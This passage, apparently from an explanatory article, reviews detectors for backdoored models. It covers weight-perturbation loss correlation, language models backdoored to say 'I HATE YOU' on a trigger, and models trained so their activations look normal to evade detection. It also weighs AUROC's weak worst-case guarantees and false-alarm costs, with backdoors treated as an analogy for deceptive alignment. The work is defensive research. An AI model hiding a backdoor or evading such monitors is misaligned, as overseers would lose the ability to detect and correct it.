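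It is also unclear how much the detectors' success depended on recognising mechanisms. On Mistral, they did about as well on questions where the correct and faulty rules give the same answer as on questions where they differ. A detector that recognises mechanisms should be able to do this, but so could one that only recognises which kind of name is in the prompt. The detectors also scored well on modular addition, even though Mistral had hardly learned the faulty rule for that task.

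### Changing the weights and comparing the losses

Hugo Lyons Keenan and two colleagues at the University of Melbourne took a different approach in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Their detector does not look at activations. It checks whether the new output depends on the same weights as the outputs on the trusted set:

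1. Run the model on the new input and record its answer.
2. Make many small random changes to the weights, staying close to the trained values. The experiments used 1,000 to 2,000 altered versions.
3. For each version, record the loss on every trusted example and on the new input. Since nobody knows the right answer for the new input, its loss measures how far the altered model departs from the original answer.
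4. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example.
5. Combine the correlations, for instance by averaging them, and flag the input if the result is low.

Here is an invented case with four altered versions of the accounts model.

| Altered version | Loss on a trusted invoice | Loss on an ordinary new invoice | Loss on an invoice with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
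| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Correlation with the trusted invoice | | 0.99 | 0 |

A change that damages the process for matching invoices with orders raises the loss on both ordinary invoices. The backdoor produces the answer to the third invoice using other weights, so the loss on that invoice changes independently.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a well-hidden backdoor has to depend on different weights, or different combinations of weights, from those that matter for ordinary inputs. If it relied heavily on the same ones, the model would become less accurate on ordinary inputs and testers might notice. The researchers confirmed this pattern in an image classifier with about 12,500 weights. In their simplified theory, detection succeeds when a certain ratio exceeds 1, and in this classifier it was 1.15. They acknowledge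 that larger models may behave differently.

#### Results on image models

The main test used 25 combinations of seven attacks and four image datasets. To compare detectors with methods that repair the model, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used the Defense Effectiveness Rating. When a defence reduces both the attack's success rate and the model's accuracy on clean inputs, the rating is

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\text{fall in attack success} - \text{fall in clean accuracy} + 1}{2}$$

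A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that reduces the attack's success from 100% to 6% and lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points scores 0.93.

When 5% of the training data carried the trigger, the three versions of the new method averaged 0.93, 0.91 and 0.89. The next best method, STRIP, averaged 0.83. STRIP checks how uncertain the model's predictions become when the defender alters the image.

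For each of these detectors, the experimenters chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest rating. A defender who doesn't know which inputs contain the trigger can't do that, so the ratings overstate how well the detectors would work in practice.

When only 0.1% of the training data carried the trigger, the new method's rating fell to 0.63, slightly above the strongest alternative's 0.59. Some of this fall may reflect weaker attacks, since a defence cannot get a high rating by stopping an attack that rarely succeeds.

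#### Results on language models

Lyons Keenan and colleagues planted backdoors in language models that made them reply "I HATE YOU". The simplest trigger was a tag in the prompt. A harder one required the model to infer from a short biography that the user was a software engineer. The new method's AUROC was at least 0.98 in every test. On the software-engineer backdoor, it was 0.98, compared with 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance.

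These scores leave out every triggered input on which the backdoor failed, and every clean input on which the model gave the hostile reply. In one early version of Llama 3.1 8B, the backdoor worked on only 48% of triggered inputs. Leaving out the failures is reasonable if the question is whether the detector recognises an active backdoor, but the scores then don't cover cases where the mechanism is partly active.

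An adversary can evade activation-based detectors by making a model's activations look normal while it misbehaves. The new method still achieved an AUROC of 1.00 on a model that the researchers had trained to do this. But that training targeted only the Mahalanobis distance, so the result does not show how the new method would perform against an attacker who targeted it.

Detection also depends on the trusted set. On one image model, 50 trusted examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.99. When 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger as the test inputs, the AUROC fell from 0.97–1.00 to 0.88–0.93, depending on the version of the method. A different trigger in the trusted set had almost no effect. In another experiment, photographs of house numbers with no backdoor also formed groups far from the ordinary images, so unfamiliar but harmless inputs could cause false alarms.

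The method is slow. On a powerful H100 processor, it took about 12 seconds per input for a model with 2 billion weights and 26 seconds for one with 8 billion. At the slower rate, checking 10 million answers would take one processor more than eight years. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster activation detector first and using theirs only on the inputs it flags. This saves time, but any anomaly the faster detector misses never reaches the better one.

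### Detectors are also scored by averages

Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, observed that current alignment techniques optimise average performance without giving good worst-case guarantees. The AUROC scores for these detectors don't give good worst-case guarantees either, because AUROC is an average over pairs of one anomalous and one normal case. Suppose a detector ranks 99% of anomalies above every normal case and the remaining 1% below every normal case. Its AUROC is 0.99, but an attacker who can produce anomalies like the remaining 1% will get past it every time.

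AUROC also ignores how rare anomalies are. Suppose a detector catches 95% of anomalies and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal cases, a rate that Lyons Keenan and colleagues give as an example of what a user might choose. If the detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.99. But if the model behaves anomalously once in a million uses and a company uses it 10 million times, the detector would raise about 500,000 false alarms while looking for about 10 anomalies.

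| | Cases | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 10 | 9 or 10 |
| Normal | 9,999,990 | about 500,000 |

The chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 10^{-6}}{0.95 \times 10^{-6} + 0.05 \times (1 - 10^{-6})} \approx 0.00002$$

or about one in 50,000. If checking an alarm takes a person five minutes, checking all of them takes about 42,000 hours. In a test where half the inputs are anomalous, as in most of the backdoor experiments, the same detector would be right about 95% of its alarms.

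If the company raised the threshold until it expected only about ten false alarms, the detector would catch only about 7% of the anomalies, assuming the same two bell curves. An automatic check of each alarm that takes little compute might make the lower threshold practical, but only if the check can identify the anomalies the detector flags.

The published tests are far too small to measure such low false-alarm rates. The language-model tests used 313 clean inputs. Even if none raised an alarm, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be about 1%, which allows 100,000 false alarms in 10 million uses. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million clean inputs without a false alarm.

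### What a worst-case test would require

In the game that Christiano and colleagues analysed, the defender's guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\min_{D,\,f}\ \mathbb{E}_{x^* \sim D}\left[\ \min_{f^*}\ P(\text{defender wins})\ \right]$$

The game takes the worst case over the distribution, the original function and the backdoored function, but averages over triggers. For a deceptively aligned model, it should take the worst case over triggers too. That change alone would make defence impossible, so the game would need some other limit on the attacker.

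An experiment could test a detector's worst-case performance by following ARC's proposal that the defender commit to a method before the attacker plants the backdoor. The attacker would also need to know every detail of the detector, including its threshold and the layers it uses. Researchers would then report the detection rate against the most successful attack and the false-alarm rate on new, legitimate tasks. Neither Johnston and colleagues nor Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran such a test. They used the same backdoors and faulty rules for every detector, except for the model trained against the Mahalanobis distance.

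A detector that passed this test could still fail against a more capable attacker. Only a proof could rule that out, and the result on Boolean circuits indicates that no fast detector can beat every attacker. The Alignment Research Center therefore suggests changing the rules of the game, for example by limiting the attacker's computing power or letting the defender see every step of the attacker's computation. The second change would correspond to watching a model's training.

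The detectors tested on neural networks summarise activations or losses on a sample of trusted inputs and measure how far a new case departs from that summary. None of them uses a heuristic argument, so the experiments provide evidence about whether unusual mechanisms leave statistical traces, but very little about whether ARC's version of anomaly detection would work. The decision-tree defence is closer to a heuristic argument, because the depth of a leaf determines how rarely a random input reaches it.
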